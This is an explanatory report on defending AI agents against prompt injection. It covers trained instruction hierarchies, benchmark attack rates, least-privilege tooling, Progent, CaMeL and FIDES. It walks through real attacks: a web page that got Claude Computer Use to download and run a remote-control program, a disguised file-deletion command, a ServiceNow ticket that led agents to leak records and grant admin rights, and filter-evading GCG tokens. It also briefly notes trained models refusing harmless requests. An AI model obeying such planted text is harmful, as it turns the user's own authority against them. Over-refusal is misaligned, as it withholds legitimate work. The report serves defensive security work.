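In the first tests, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the training increased resistance to attacks by up to 63 percent. Resistance rose by up to 34 percent for kinds of attack the researchers had left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Simply describing the ranks in the developer's instructions worked much less well. The trained model refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues thought it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini.

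Model providers now commonly train models to prioritize higher-ranked instructions over lower-ranked ones. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations near the top as more serious.

A wrong label does more damage once a model has learned to trust certain labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that even ordinary training conversations teach models to trust high-ranked text, because the model nearly always obeys it there. Attackers exploit this trust by forging the marks of a higher rank inside a tool result. Text can also be mislabeled without an attacker, as when Claude Code and Codex inserted automatic summaries as messages from the user. A team should pass outside text to the model only as a tool result and check that no later step moves it into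 a user or developer message.

### How the methods fared in a second test

The original tests of StruQ and SecAlign relied mainly on one planted instruction, which told the model to print a particular word. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests with a wide range of tasks. Its first benchmark has seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, and its second has multiple-choice questions. Each test paired a task from the developer with another from the attacker.

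The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on the two benchmarks. In the three attack columns, 1 means the model always completed the attacker's task perfectly. The hand-written attack combines a fake finished answer with a demand to ignore earlier instructions.

| Model | Hand-written attack | GCG | GCG adapted to the defence | Ordinary tasks, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.65 / 0.45 |
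| Llama 3 8B with StruQ | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| Llama 3 8B with SecAlign | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.48 / 0.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 / 0.75 | not tested | not tested | 0.71 / 0.73 |

StruQ and SecAlign both helped a great deal against the hand-written attack. Jia and colleagues also adapted GCG, using the fact that a model represents each token as a list of numbers. Because the filter deletes the reserved separators, they used the ordinary tokens whose numbers were closest to those of the separators. These tokens passed through the filter and made the attack more effective.

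Both defences also lower the model's score on ordinary tasks by 17 to 26 percent. The original evaluations did not show this drop because they compared the trained models with an older, quite different model. A judge preferred StruQ's answers to the undefended Llama's 22 percent of the time and SecAlign's 36 percent of the time, whereas equally good models would each win about half the time.

GPT-4o mini kept its general ability but usually did what the attacker wanted. We can't tell how much the instruction hierarchy helped, because there was no version of GPT-4o mini without it for comparison. Jia and colleagues also describe each prompt as an instruction and data joined in one string, so a product that labels outside text as a tool result might do better. Still, the result shows that the training had not made the model safe against simple injections.

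GCG requires access to the model's internals, which attackers on a commercial service don't have, but they can still rewrite their text and try again.

### What repeated attempts add

Attackers can succeed far more often if they keep trying. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Some competing models had rates as high as 92 percent.

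The figures come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, describes the benchmark as a test of tool use. Gray Swan collected attacks from expert red-teamers and kept those that worked on several models, so the attacks were fixed before the test. The system card's description of the benchmark doesn't mention any product safeguards.

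Narisetty and colleagues say these figures are for programming, but the programming figures in Anthropic's card are lower. Without safeguards, and with the model using extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting), adaptive attacks succeeded 0.3 percent of the time with one attempt and 10.0 percent of the time within 200 attempts.

If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.953ⁿ. The reported figures rise more slowly:

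| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Reported | If 37% of cases always resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

The last column comes from a simple model of what may be happening, in which 37 percent of the cases resist every attack and each attempt on the other 63 percent has about a 7.5 percent chance of success. The average for a single attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5, or 4.7 percent, and the model's values for repeated attempts are close to the reported ones. Other mixtures would fit too, and a case that resists a hundred attempts may still fail against a better attack. The fit suggests that a low average can come from a mix of very safe tasks and quite vulnerable ones, and a product team doesn't know in advance which of its own tasks are vulnerable.

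### Results for models released in 2026

Progress since then has been large but uneven. In computer-use tests, where the model operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every attack, even at 200 attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time at one attempt and 78.6 percent within 200, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. After Opus 4.5's perfect score, Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks, so a harder test may account for part of the difference.

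In July 2026, Anthropic published four sets of results for Claude Opus 5. The table shows the results with extended thinking. In the last two columns, a scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Attacks | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt, no safeguards | Broken, no safeguards | Broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agent tasks | Fixed, from a competition | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | not reported |
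| Programming | Adaptive, refined on earlier models | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Adaptive, refined on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | Adaptive, by professional red-teamers | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In programming, fewer than 6 attempts in 1,000 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in almost a third of the scenarios. The attacker had also practised on earlier models rather than on Opus 5, so it was less closely adapted to its target than the attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

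The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was based on a test in which Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browsing scenarios. The model was tested with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which checks what the model reads and blocks dangerous tool calls. Auto mode also reduced the number of broken scenarios for the older Opus 4.8 from 81 to 1, so much of the result is due to the safeguards. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real use, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and attackers will look for situations the sample left out.

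Anthropic also ran the fixed test on other companies' models. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5 percent of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, were 30.4 and 43.9 percent. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards. It did not treat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as comparable because the competition that produced the attacks had targeted that model.

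The companies' own reports are hard to compare because their tests allow different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat's overview of earlier system cards lists campaigns of 200 attempts for Opus 4.5 but single-attempt tests for several OpenAI models. A buyer who sees only a percentage could prefer the model that faced the easier test.

### Do steady gains make a product safe?

The laboratories argue that these gains make attacks rarer and harder to carry out. In Anthropic's programming test, about one attempt in 14 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and about one in 180 against Opus 5. Anthropic calls its test conditions "deliberately permissive", because the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and gets many attempts. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how a company has set up its assistant, and each failure gives the company another chance to notice him. This argument is fairly strong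 when the attacker has one target and little time, but weaker when he can buy the product and practise on it.

Narisetty and colleagues make the critics' case that a defence that fails more often as the attacker keeps trying reduces the number of incidents but does not limit it. If a company's assistants read 5,000 texts as strong as those in the fixed test, about ten would still succeed at a success rate of 0.2 percent. The damage from each depends on what the assistant can reach and do, which training the model doesn't change.

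OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as quoted by Narisetty and colleagues. Anthropic wrote that the Opus 4.5 results showed progress but did not mean the problem was solved.

The two sides agree on more than their emphasis suggests. A lower attack success rate prevents real losses, so a team should prefer a more resistant model when it can. But the rate is an average over scenarios someone else chose, and it doesn't limit what one successful attack can do. Controls outside the model have to set that limit.

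### Choosing and using a trained model

A team comparing models should ask the vendor whether the test attacks were adaptive, how many attempts each scenario allowed and which safeguards were on. It should also ask for the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, because a low success rate per attempt can hide scenarios where the model is vulnerable.

The ranking of models changes with the task and the settings. Without safeguards, attacks broke 9 browser scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5 and 11 with Opus 5, but on the fixed test the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 5.9 percent for Sonnet 5 and 2.0 percent for Opus 5. Extended thinking lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.4 to 7.0 percent in programming but raised it from 17.8 to 31.5 percent in browsing. A team should therefore test the exact model, settings and tools it plans to ship, and test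 again whenever it changes one of them.

The product's design can also make planted instructions easier to resist. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that this goal is more tractable when the model has a narrow task and structured input. An email assistant that reads whole messages and may call any tool has to resist any instruction an outsider could write. If a model only has to judge whether a proposed change of plan is reasonable, the surrounding code can give it a short description of the change and withhold the email that prompted it. The attacker then has far less influence over the decision, and developers can train and test the model for that one judgement.

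## Giving tools only the access a task needs

In October 2024, a few days after Anthropic released Claude Computer Use, Johann Rehberger used a web page to take control of a computer that Claude was operating. The product lets the model see the screen, use the mouse and keyboard, and run commands. Rehberger's page contained one sentence asking the reader to download and launch a "support tool".

Embrace The Red reports that Rehberger first tried to get Claude to fetch the program from the command line, but Claude objected to the untrusted address. It then clicked a link in the browser without objecting. When it couldn't find the file in the download folder, it searched for it, changed its permissions so that the computer would run it, and started it. The program connected to Rehberger's server, which let him control the machine. His sentence hadn't mentioned the search or the permissions.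 Claude worked out those steps itself, as it would for a user who wanted the program.

The same month, *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024) showed that the product could be made to delete every file on its system. The user had asked Claude to set up some software by following a PDF that contained the delete command. Claude identified the plain command as dangerous and stopped, but ran it after Martin disguised it and added a claim that the machine was for security testing. Martin recommends software that detects injections, which his employer sells. But the disguised command could do this much damage only because the agent had permission to delete every file.

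Along with its warning, Anthropic supplied a reference version that ran in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. An attack like Martin's would therefore destroy the container's files rather than the user's.

### An agent with the user's authority

Claude was a confused deputy in both attacks, because it used the user's authority to carry out a stranger's request. Rehberger had no account on the computer, but the operating system checked the user's permission to run programs, which the user had. It had no record that the request to run this one came from a web page.

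In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out two computer security principles for controlling access. Least privilege means giving each component only the access its present task needs, and complete mediation means checking every access against the rules. Narisetty and colleagues apply both to agents. They add a requirement from 1972 that the program doing the checking should be small enough to verify, so a language model can't do this job. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended safe defaults, which means the program refuses anything no rule permits.

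A product team can turn these principles into settings:

- Credentials, the digital keys an agent uses to reach other systems, should open one resource and expire soon. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends issuing them for each task and keeping them out of the model's context, where an injection could get at them.
- Reading and writing should need separate permissions. A coding agent can likewise propose a change without the right to put it into production.
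- Permissions should depend on the task. An assistant that may send mail when the user asks for a reply doesn't need that right when the user asks for a summary.
- Rules should cover a tool's arguments, the values the model fills in when it calls the tool. A payment tool could accept only existing suppliers and amounts below a limit.
- Programs and browsers should run in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and servers they can reach. The browser in it shouldn't be logged in to the user's accounts.

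A sandbox has to restrict network access as well as file access. Keeping Claude away from the user's documents would not have stopped Rehberger, because his program only had to reach his server. If the sandbox had allowed connections only to approved servers, Claude could not have opened his page or downloaded the program.

To decide where these limits matter most, a team can identify the most serious thing an agent can do before someone or something else has to decide, which OpenAI calls the "maximum completed effect". For Claude Computer Use with open network access, this was running any program a stranger chose.

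### When a weak agent can call a strong one

Limiting one agent's tools achieves little if it can ask a more powerful agent for help. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets, and its Now Assist agents can find each other and share work. In November 2025, the security firm AppOmni published an attack in which its researcher Aaron Costello exploited this:

1. The attacker has an ordinary account, which lets him create tickets but not read other people's. He creates a ticket whose description tells any agent reading it to copy the text of a confidential ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it can't do so itself.
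2. An administrator asks an agent to categorise the attacker's ticket. This agent's job is only to read tickets and summarise them.
3. The agent follows the description, and the software finds it a second agent that can read, create and update records.
4. The second agent copies the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where he can read it.

The agents acted with the administrator's rights because by default they use the rights of whoever started the interaction. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and to email records out.

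A review of the categorising agent alone would have found nothing alarming, since its own tools could barely do any harm. But through the agents it could call, it could do anything they could. Three default settings widened this access: the available models supported searching for other agents, agents deployed in the same place joined the same team, and each new agent was visible to its team. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the cause was these settings and not a bug in the AI.

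ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were working as designed. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that the company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default. AppOmni advises customers to put agents with different jobs in separate teams and to require a person's approval before a tool changes records or sends mail. Separate teams limit what an agent can do after a ticket misleads it, but they don't stop the ticket from misleading it. AppOmni sells software that monitors agents, though customers can make both changes without it.

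### Two rules about dangerous combinations

The ServiceNow agents were dangerous because of what they could do together. Two published rules help a team spot such combinations early. One is based on the lethal trifecta, the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) is mainly for people who combine tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, makes it easy to combine tools from different vendors, and no single vendor sees the full set. One tool can also supply all three parts, as GitHub's did in the attack through a project's public issue list.

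Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions or some other reliable check must validate them. In Meta's example of an email assistant, developers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after approval.

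The table applies both rules to four agents, all of which read untrusted content and act without supervision.

| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use on a machine with no private data | Acceptable | Acceptable | An attacker controls the machine |
| The ServiceNow team | Dangerous | Needs supervision | Stolen records, a new administrator |
| An assistant that reads all mail and can add private calendar entries | Acceptable | Needs supervision | A false appointment |
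| A research assistant that sees the user's calendar and opens only addresses from a trusted index | Dangerous | Acceptable | A slow leak, a few characters at a time |

Neither rule restricts the first agent enough. Willison's rule covers only data theft, so it doesn't apply to a hijacked machine or a deleted disk. Meta's rule should cover those harms, but it treats an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things as safe when no private data is involved. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison, posting as simonw (2025), objected that this combination can still do harm, though he recognized that adding an exception would spoil the rule's simplicity.

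The rules can also be too strict because they ignore how much harm each action could do. Adding an appointment and transferring money both change something, so under Meta's rule both need supervision if the agent also reads outside mail and private data. Under a strict reading of Willison's rule, any web request counts as a way to send data out, whether it can carry a whole mailbox or a single letter of text.

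Meta also allows an agent to switch configurations during a session. It could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. That loss must be permanent because the web text stays in the context and can still influence the model. If the internal systems are important, the agent should also lose permission to change them.

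Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule is a good first check on a design, but it doesn't determine which folder the system can access or which recipients to allow.

### Checking every tool call in code

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and controls which calls go through. Its rules name a tool and set conditions on the arguments. Before each call, ordinary code looks for a rule that forbids it, then for one that allows it, and blocks the call if it finds neither. The agent receives an error message that explains the refusal and repeats the user's request, so it can carry on with the task.

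Writing rules by hand for every possible request would be impractical, so a language model writes the first set from the user's request, before the agent has read any untrusted content. It may then propose changes as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' main example, the user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says:

| What the agent has just learned | Proposed rules | What happens to the proposal |
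|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Search for Alice's email, and nothing else | Becomes the first set of rules |
| The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack | Add reading 20 recent emails, looking up the Slack account and sending Slack messages | Needs approval, because it allows more |
| The user's Slack name is "alice" | Send Slack messages only to "alice" | Takes effect automatically, because it allows less |
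| One of the recent emails contains an order to forward the inbox to a stranger | Perhaps add sending email | Needs approval, which the user can refuse |

If the agent tries to forward the inbox anyway, the code blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email. The agent then posts the summary as planned. This approach can handle a request like "do whatever Priya asks in her last email".

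When a model proposes new rules for which tool calls an agent can make, an SMT solver, a program that decides questions of logic, compares them with the current rules. The new rules take effect automatically only if every call they allow is already allowed. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an injection causes the model to propose broader rules.

An attacker could still influence how the rules are narrowed. After the second step in the example, the rules allow Slack messages to anyone. If an attacker could forge the result of the account lookup, the model might restrict messages to the attacker's name instead of the user's. The solver would accept this because the new rules allow less than the old ones. A team should take the names and addresses for its rules from sources that outsiders can't edit, such as the company directory.

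### What the Progent figures measure

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues compared it with a simpler defence, in which a model removes whole tools before the task begins. That defence stopped fewer attacks and left the agent completing fewer tasks, because it did not restrict the arguments passed to a tool, and so either removed a tool the user needed or allowed every use of it.

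On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

The 1.0 percent comes from a test in which the software approved every expansion of the rules, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee gave no protection there, because an attacker who got the model to propose a new permission would have received it. The low rate therefore shows that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible rules, but does not guarantee that it will. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may loosen the rules in this way, and that people also make mistakes when they write rules by hand.

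Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks aimed at this weakness, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. They also tested other ways to handle changes, including keeping the first set of rules fixed, which let attacks succeed 2.5 percent of the time. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded, but the researchers assumed a careful reviewer who would never approve an attacker's address. Only 6 percent of the proposed changes needed approval.

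In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published an independent test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both acted as the agent and wrote the rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack presented the attacker's action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, to try to get the model to add a rule for it.

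| Setting | Attack success, no defence | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office suite | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their disguise also made the text less forceful, so the agent obeyed it less often. The low success rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to Progent.

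The office suite is the setting closest to the email assistant, but it can't show whether Progent improves security, because the small model ignored every injection even without a defence. With Progent, the model completed only about half as many tasks in that suite. Across the three settings, Progent also required about 15 times as many language-model calls per task. Shi and colleagues had found almost no loss of completed tasks with GPT-4o, so some of the loss here probably comes from the small model writing poor rules.

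The replication used one defence, one small model and one template for the adaptive attack, and it has not been peer-reviewed. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, so they have a commercial interest in its success. They acknowledge the main gap, which is that nobody has yet tested the defence against a strong attack that uses only tools the agent is already allowed to use.

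Progent also can't protect the kind of agent Rehberger attacked. A rule can limit the recipient of an email, but when an agent operates a screen, the tool call may contain only the position of a click, which doesn't show what the click will do. Shi and colleagues suggest limiting clicks to certain regions of the screen as future work. Until someone develops that, such agents have to rely mostly on the sandbox for protection.

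### Counting everyone who influenced an action

Progent compares a tool call with the user's task but doesn't record who wrote the text that led to the call. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes recording this and allowing an action only if everyone whose text influenced it has permission to take that action. The permissions come from the organisation's existing access controls, so nobody has to write new ones for the agent.

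Suppose Ava can create calendar events, update customer records and issue refunds, while Ben can only update records. An agent working for Ava starts with her three permissions. Once it has read a report by Ben, it can only update records, because that is the only permission they share. Each additional author whose text it reads can reduce its permissions further. In the ServiceNow case, this rule would have stopped the agents from giving the attacker administrator rights, because the ticket's author did not have permission to assign roles.

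Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that a defence that sees only the text can't enforce such a rule because, like a detector, it must treat identical documents the same way whether they come from a colleague or an attacker.

Under this rule, the order in which an agent reads and acts matters. A task might need one action based on Ava's document and another based on Ben's, where neither person is allowed to perform the other's action. An agent that reads both documents first can take neither action, but it can finish the task if it reads Ava's document and acts on it before reading Ben's. Reordering doesn't help when a single action needs both documents.

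The rule would be very strict for an email assistant. A supplier has no permissions in the company's systems, so after reading a supplier's email the assistant could not even add a delivery date to the calendar. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about how many useful tasks an agent could still complete under the rule. Their AgentDojo runs involved only reading, so the runs don't show whether the rule stops attacks in practice.

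They prove that the rule prevents an agent from exceeding anyone's permissions, provided the system knows the author of everything that influenced the model. This condition is hard to meet. If Ava copies a stranger's paragraph into her own document and the system records only her as the author, it has no record of the stranger's influence. The proof also doesn't cover messages or data theft, and a permission to issue refunds doesn't by itself limit the amount. CaMeL and FIDES, covered in the next section, track more closely where each piece of data came from.

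### The email assistant's permissions for two tasks

The office assistant from the first section has four tools. The table shows what each could do for two ordinary requests.

| | "Summarise this morning's mail" | "Send the flooring supplier our floor plan" |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Messages that arrived this morning | Messages to and from the supplier |
| Search shared files | No access | The renovation folder, reading only |
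| Open web pages | No access | No access |
| Send mail | No access | One message to the supplier, with one attachment from the folder |
| Permissions expire | When the summary appears | When the message goes out |

Code should choose the column based only on the employee's request, before the assistant reads any mail. It should take the supplier's address from the company's own records. If the request fits no column, the assistant can start with read-only permissions and ask for more.

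With these permissions, an attacker could no longer use the invoice's hidden instructions to steal the payroll file. During the summary, the assistant can't search files or send mail. During the second task, it sees the invoice only if the supplier sent it, and even then it can't open the payroll file, which isn't in the renovation folder.

The supplier, or someone who has taken over his mailbox, can still do harm during the second task. His last email might contain an instruction to attach the "current budget" instead of the floor plan. If that file is in the same folder, every rule in the table allows the assistant to send it, and he learns how much the company is willing to pay. Code can prevent this by letting the assistant attach only the file the employee has picked. He could still influence the wording of the message, for example by getting the assistant to accept a later delivery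 date. A template with fixed wording would prevent that too, but the assistant would no longer be writing the email.

The summary can also do harm, even though it needs only one permission. Hidden text could make the assistant leave out a complaint or report a false account number, and the employee might act on it. Rules about tool calls don't apply, because the assistant has only written an answer. Shi and colleagues don't intend Progent to stop such attacks, or attacks that steer an agent toward one legitimate option over another. They left two attacks of the second kind, which promoted a particular hotel, out of their AgentDojo tests.

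Limits on amounts and recipients leave a similar gap. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription it needs is about to expire. The vendor is on the approved list and the price is below the limit, so the agent could pay. But renewing would commit the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. To catch this with a rule, the team would have to split the payment tool in two, with separate permissions for paying existing invoices and entering new commitments.

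## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Rules about tools limit what an agent can do, but a stranger's text may still determine which of the remaining actions it takes. In the last example, a supplier's email could determine which file the agent sent from the renovation folder. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must be unable to trigger any consequential action, one that could harm the system or its surroundings. The principle also covers the agent's answers, which can contain links that leak data or text that misleads another agent later.

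The researchers think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on current models can reliably meet this standard. They look instead for more limited agents that do useful work and stay safe even when an attack on the model succeeds. Most of their designs fix the structure of a task before any outside text arrives, as parameterised queries do in SQL.

### One model plans and another reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed an early design of this kind, which divides the assistant's work between two models. The planner, which he called the privileged model, takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted content. The reader, which he called the quarantined model, processes that content but has no tools. A controller, written in ordinary code, passes material between them.

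When an employee asks for a summary of her latest email, the work goes like this:

1. The planner tells the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores the text under a name, such as VAR1, and gives the planner only the name.
2. The planner requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the reader and stores the summary as VAR2.
3. The planner tells the controller to display VAR2, and the controller fills in the text.

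An instruction in the email can take over the reader, but the reader can't send or delete anything. The planner can do both, but the instruction never reaches it. Willison lets the planner see the reader's output only when code can check it, as with a choice from a fixed list of categories.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes outside text to the planner undoes the protection. The design also treats everything the user enters as safe, so it fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text.

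### Six patterns and what an attacker can still influence

Willison's design is one of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. Each leaves the attacker something to influence.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of prepared actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, though a hostile request could make it pick the wrong action |
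| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads any content | What goes into those calls, such as the text of an email and sometimes its recipient |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, and a second step combines the answers | The answer about his own document |
| Dual model | A planner works with names, and a reader without tools processes the text | The text behind the names, such as a summary, a draft or an address |
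| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program, which calls tools and readers as it runs | The values that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer | The search or tool call that the model derived from the request |

The action selector gives the most protection but is the least helpful. A customer-service bot built this way can fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the password settings. It can't comment on the results of these actions because the model never sees them.

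Plan-then-execute still leaves room for attack. If an employee asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, a hostile calendar entry can't add another email to the plan, but it can change the contents of the one her boss receives. A fixed set of tools can also be dangerous. A file assistant that has committed to finding and moving files could still find confidential ones and move them to a public drive.

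The researchers illustrate map-reduce with a hypothetical agent that collects this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can trick that model into counting a malicious file as an invoice, but could also get a file counted by sending a real invoice. The attacker can do no more than this as long as no other text from the file reaches the model that sends the email.

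Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's own request. A customer might ask a car dealer's bot for a quote and add instructions meant to get him a large discount. The software turns his request into a database query and then deletes the request, so the model writes its answer from the results alone. The same step protects a user who unknowingly pastes in a hostile passage from a website.

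For an assistant that handles email and calendars, the researchers consider the plan-then-execute, dual-model and code-then-execute designs. In all three, hidden text in an email can still shape the reply. It could make the model that reads the email hide confidential details in invisible characters, or write instructions to the user's colleagues. That model can leak only what it receives, so the controller should give it as few documents as the task needs.

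### CaMeL: a program whose values carry labels

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* identified a gap in the dual-model design and presented a system called CaMeL to close it. The planner never sees the untrusted text, but it may act on a value that the reader model extracted from it, and an attacker may have supplied that value. Willison (2025) explains both the gap and CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

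Suppose an employee tells the email assistant to send the report to the address in Bob's last email. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps.

First, the planner turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language. It sees only the request, so it writes something like this:

```
report  = find_file("report")
email   = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
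address = ask_reader("Which address does Bob give?", email)
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

Second, an interpreter runs the program line by line, calling the tools and the reader. Third, the interpreter attaches a provenance label to every value, which records where the value came from and who may receive it. These labels are kept outside the model. A value computed from another inherits that value's origin.

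| Value | Where it came from | Who could have shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| `report` | The company's shared files | Employees with editing rights |
| `email` | Bob's last message | Bob, anyone who can write as him, and anyone whose text he forwarded |
| `address` | Derived from `email` | The same people |

Fourth, before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy written in code. The policy might always allow `get_last_email` but allow `send_email` only if the recipient is a known address.

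Nothing in Bob's email can add a line to the program, so the plan is safe. But a hidden paragraph in a message Bob forwarded could still make the reader return the attacker's address. Under the dual-model design, the controller would send the report there. CaMeL's interpreter would detect that the address is unknown and came from an email, so it would block the call or ask the employee.

The amount of protection depends on how precise the policy is. If the policy accepts every known business contact, an attacker could still use the hidden paragraph to have the report sent to a rival supplier on the list. A policy that accepts only recipients who are allowed to read the report would prevent that too. The tool should also find Bob's messages by his verified address rather than his display name, or an impostor could supply the "last email".

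Splitting the work can improve privacy. The planner has to be a capable model, but the reader's task is simpler, so a smaller model on the user's machine might handle it. The company that runs the planner would then never receive the contents of the mail.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84 percent for an undefended agent, and that no injection attack of the kinds it covers succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so each request costs nearly three times as much to process. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation and says that prompt injection is not fully solved.

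### FIDES: labels that spread and block actions

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built FIDES at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Information-flow control means labelling data, keeping the labels attached as software processes it, and checking them before the data can have an effect. CaMeL also does this, but it fixes its plan at the start. The FIDES planner chooses each step after the previous one, and it can read outside text, but doing so puts tighter limits on what it can do afterwards.

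Every piece of data has a label with two parts:

- **Integrity** is either trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both kinds is untrusted.
- **Confidentiality** is the set of people who may read the data. Anything derived from two documents may go only to people who could read both.

If Dana, Elif and Farid may read a price list, and Elif, Farid and Grace may read a contract, then only Elif and Farid may read a summary of both, because only they may read both documents.

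The conversation has a label too, which combines the labels of everything in it. When the model proposes a tool call, the call inherits the label of the whole conversation, because FIDES doesn't try to work out which part led to the call. Code then applies two rules. A consequential action needs a trusted label, and data may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Either rule can be used alone. With only the second, an injection could still make the model send a message, but the message couldn't give anyone data they weren't allowed to see.

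The first rule is very restrictive for a simple agent. An employee might ask the agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. Once the agent has read the emails, its context is untrusted. The rule would block a hostile instruction to forward her mail, but it would also block the message to her manager.

FIDES therefore uses names in place of text, as Willison's design does, but only where the text would lower the context's label. The planner still sees trusted fields. The planner has the reader summarise the emails and sends the summary by name, so the context stays trusted.

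Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden text. If the employee asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and put any meeting in her calendar, the planner needs a yes or no answer. FIDES can restrict the reader's answer to yes or no and record that restriction in the label. A policy can then accept the answer from an untrusted email where it would reject free text. After a yes, the reader extracts the date and the participants, and the calendar tool receives them by name.

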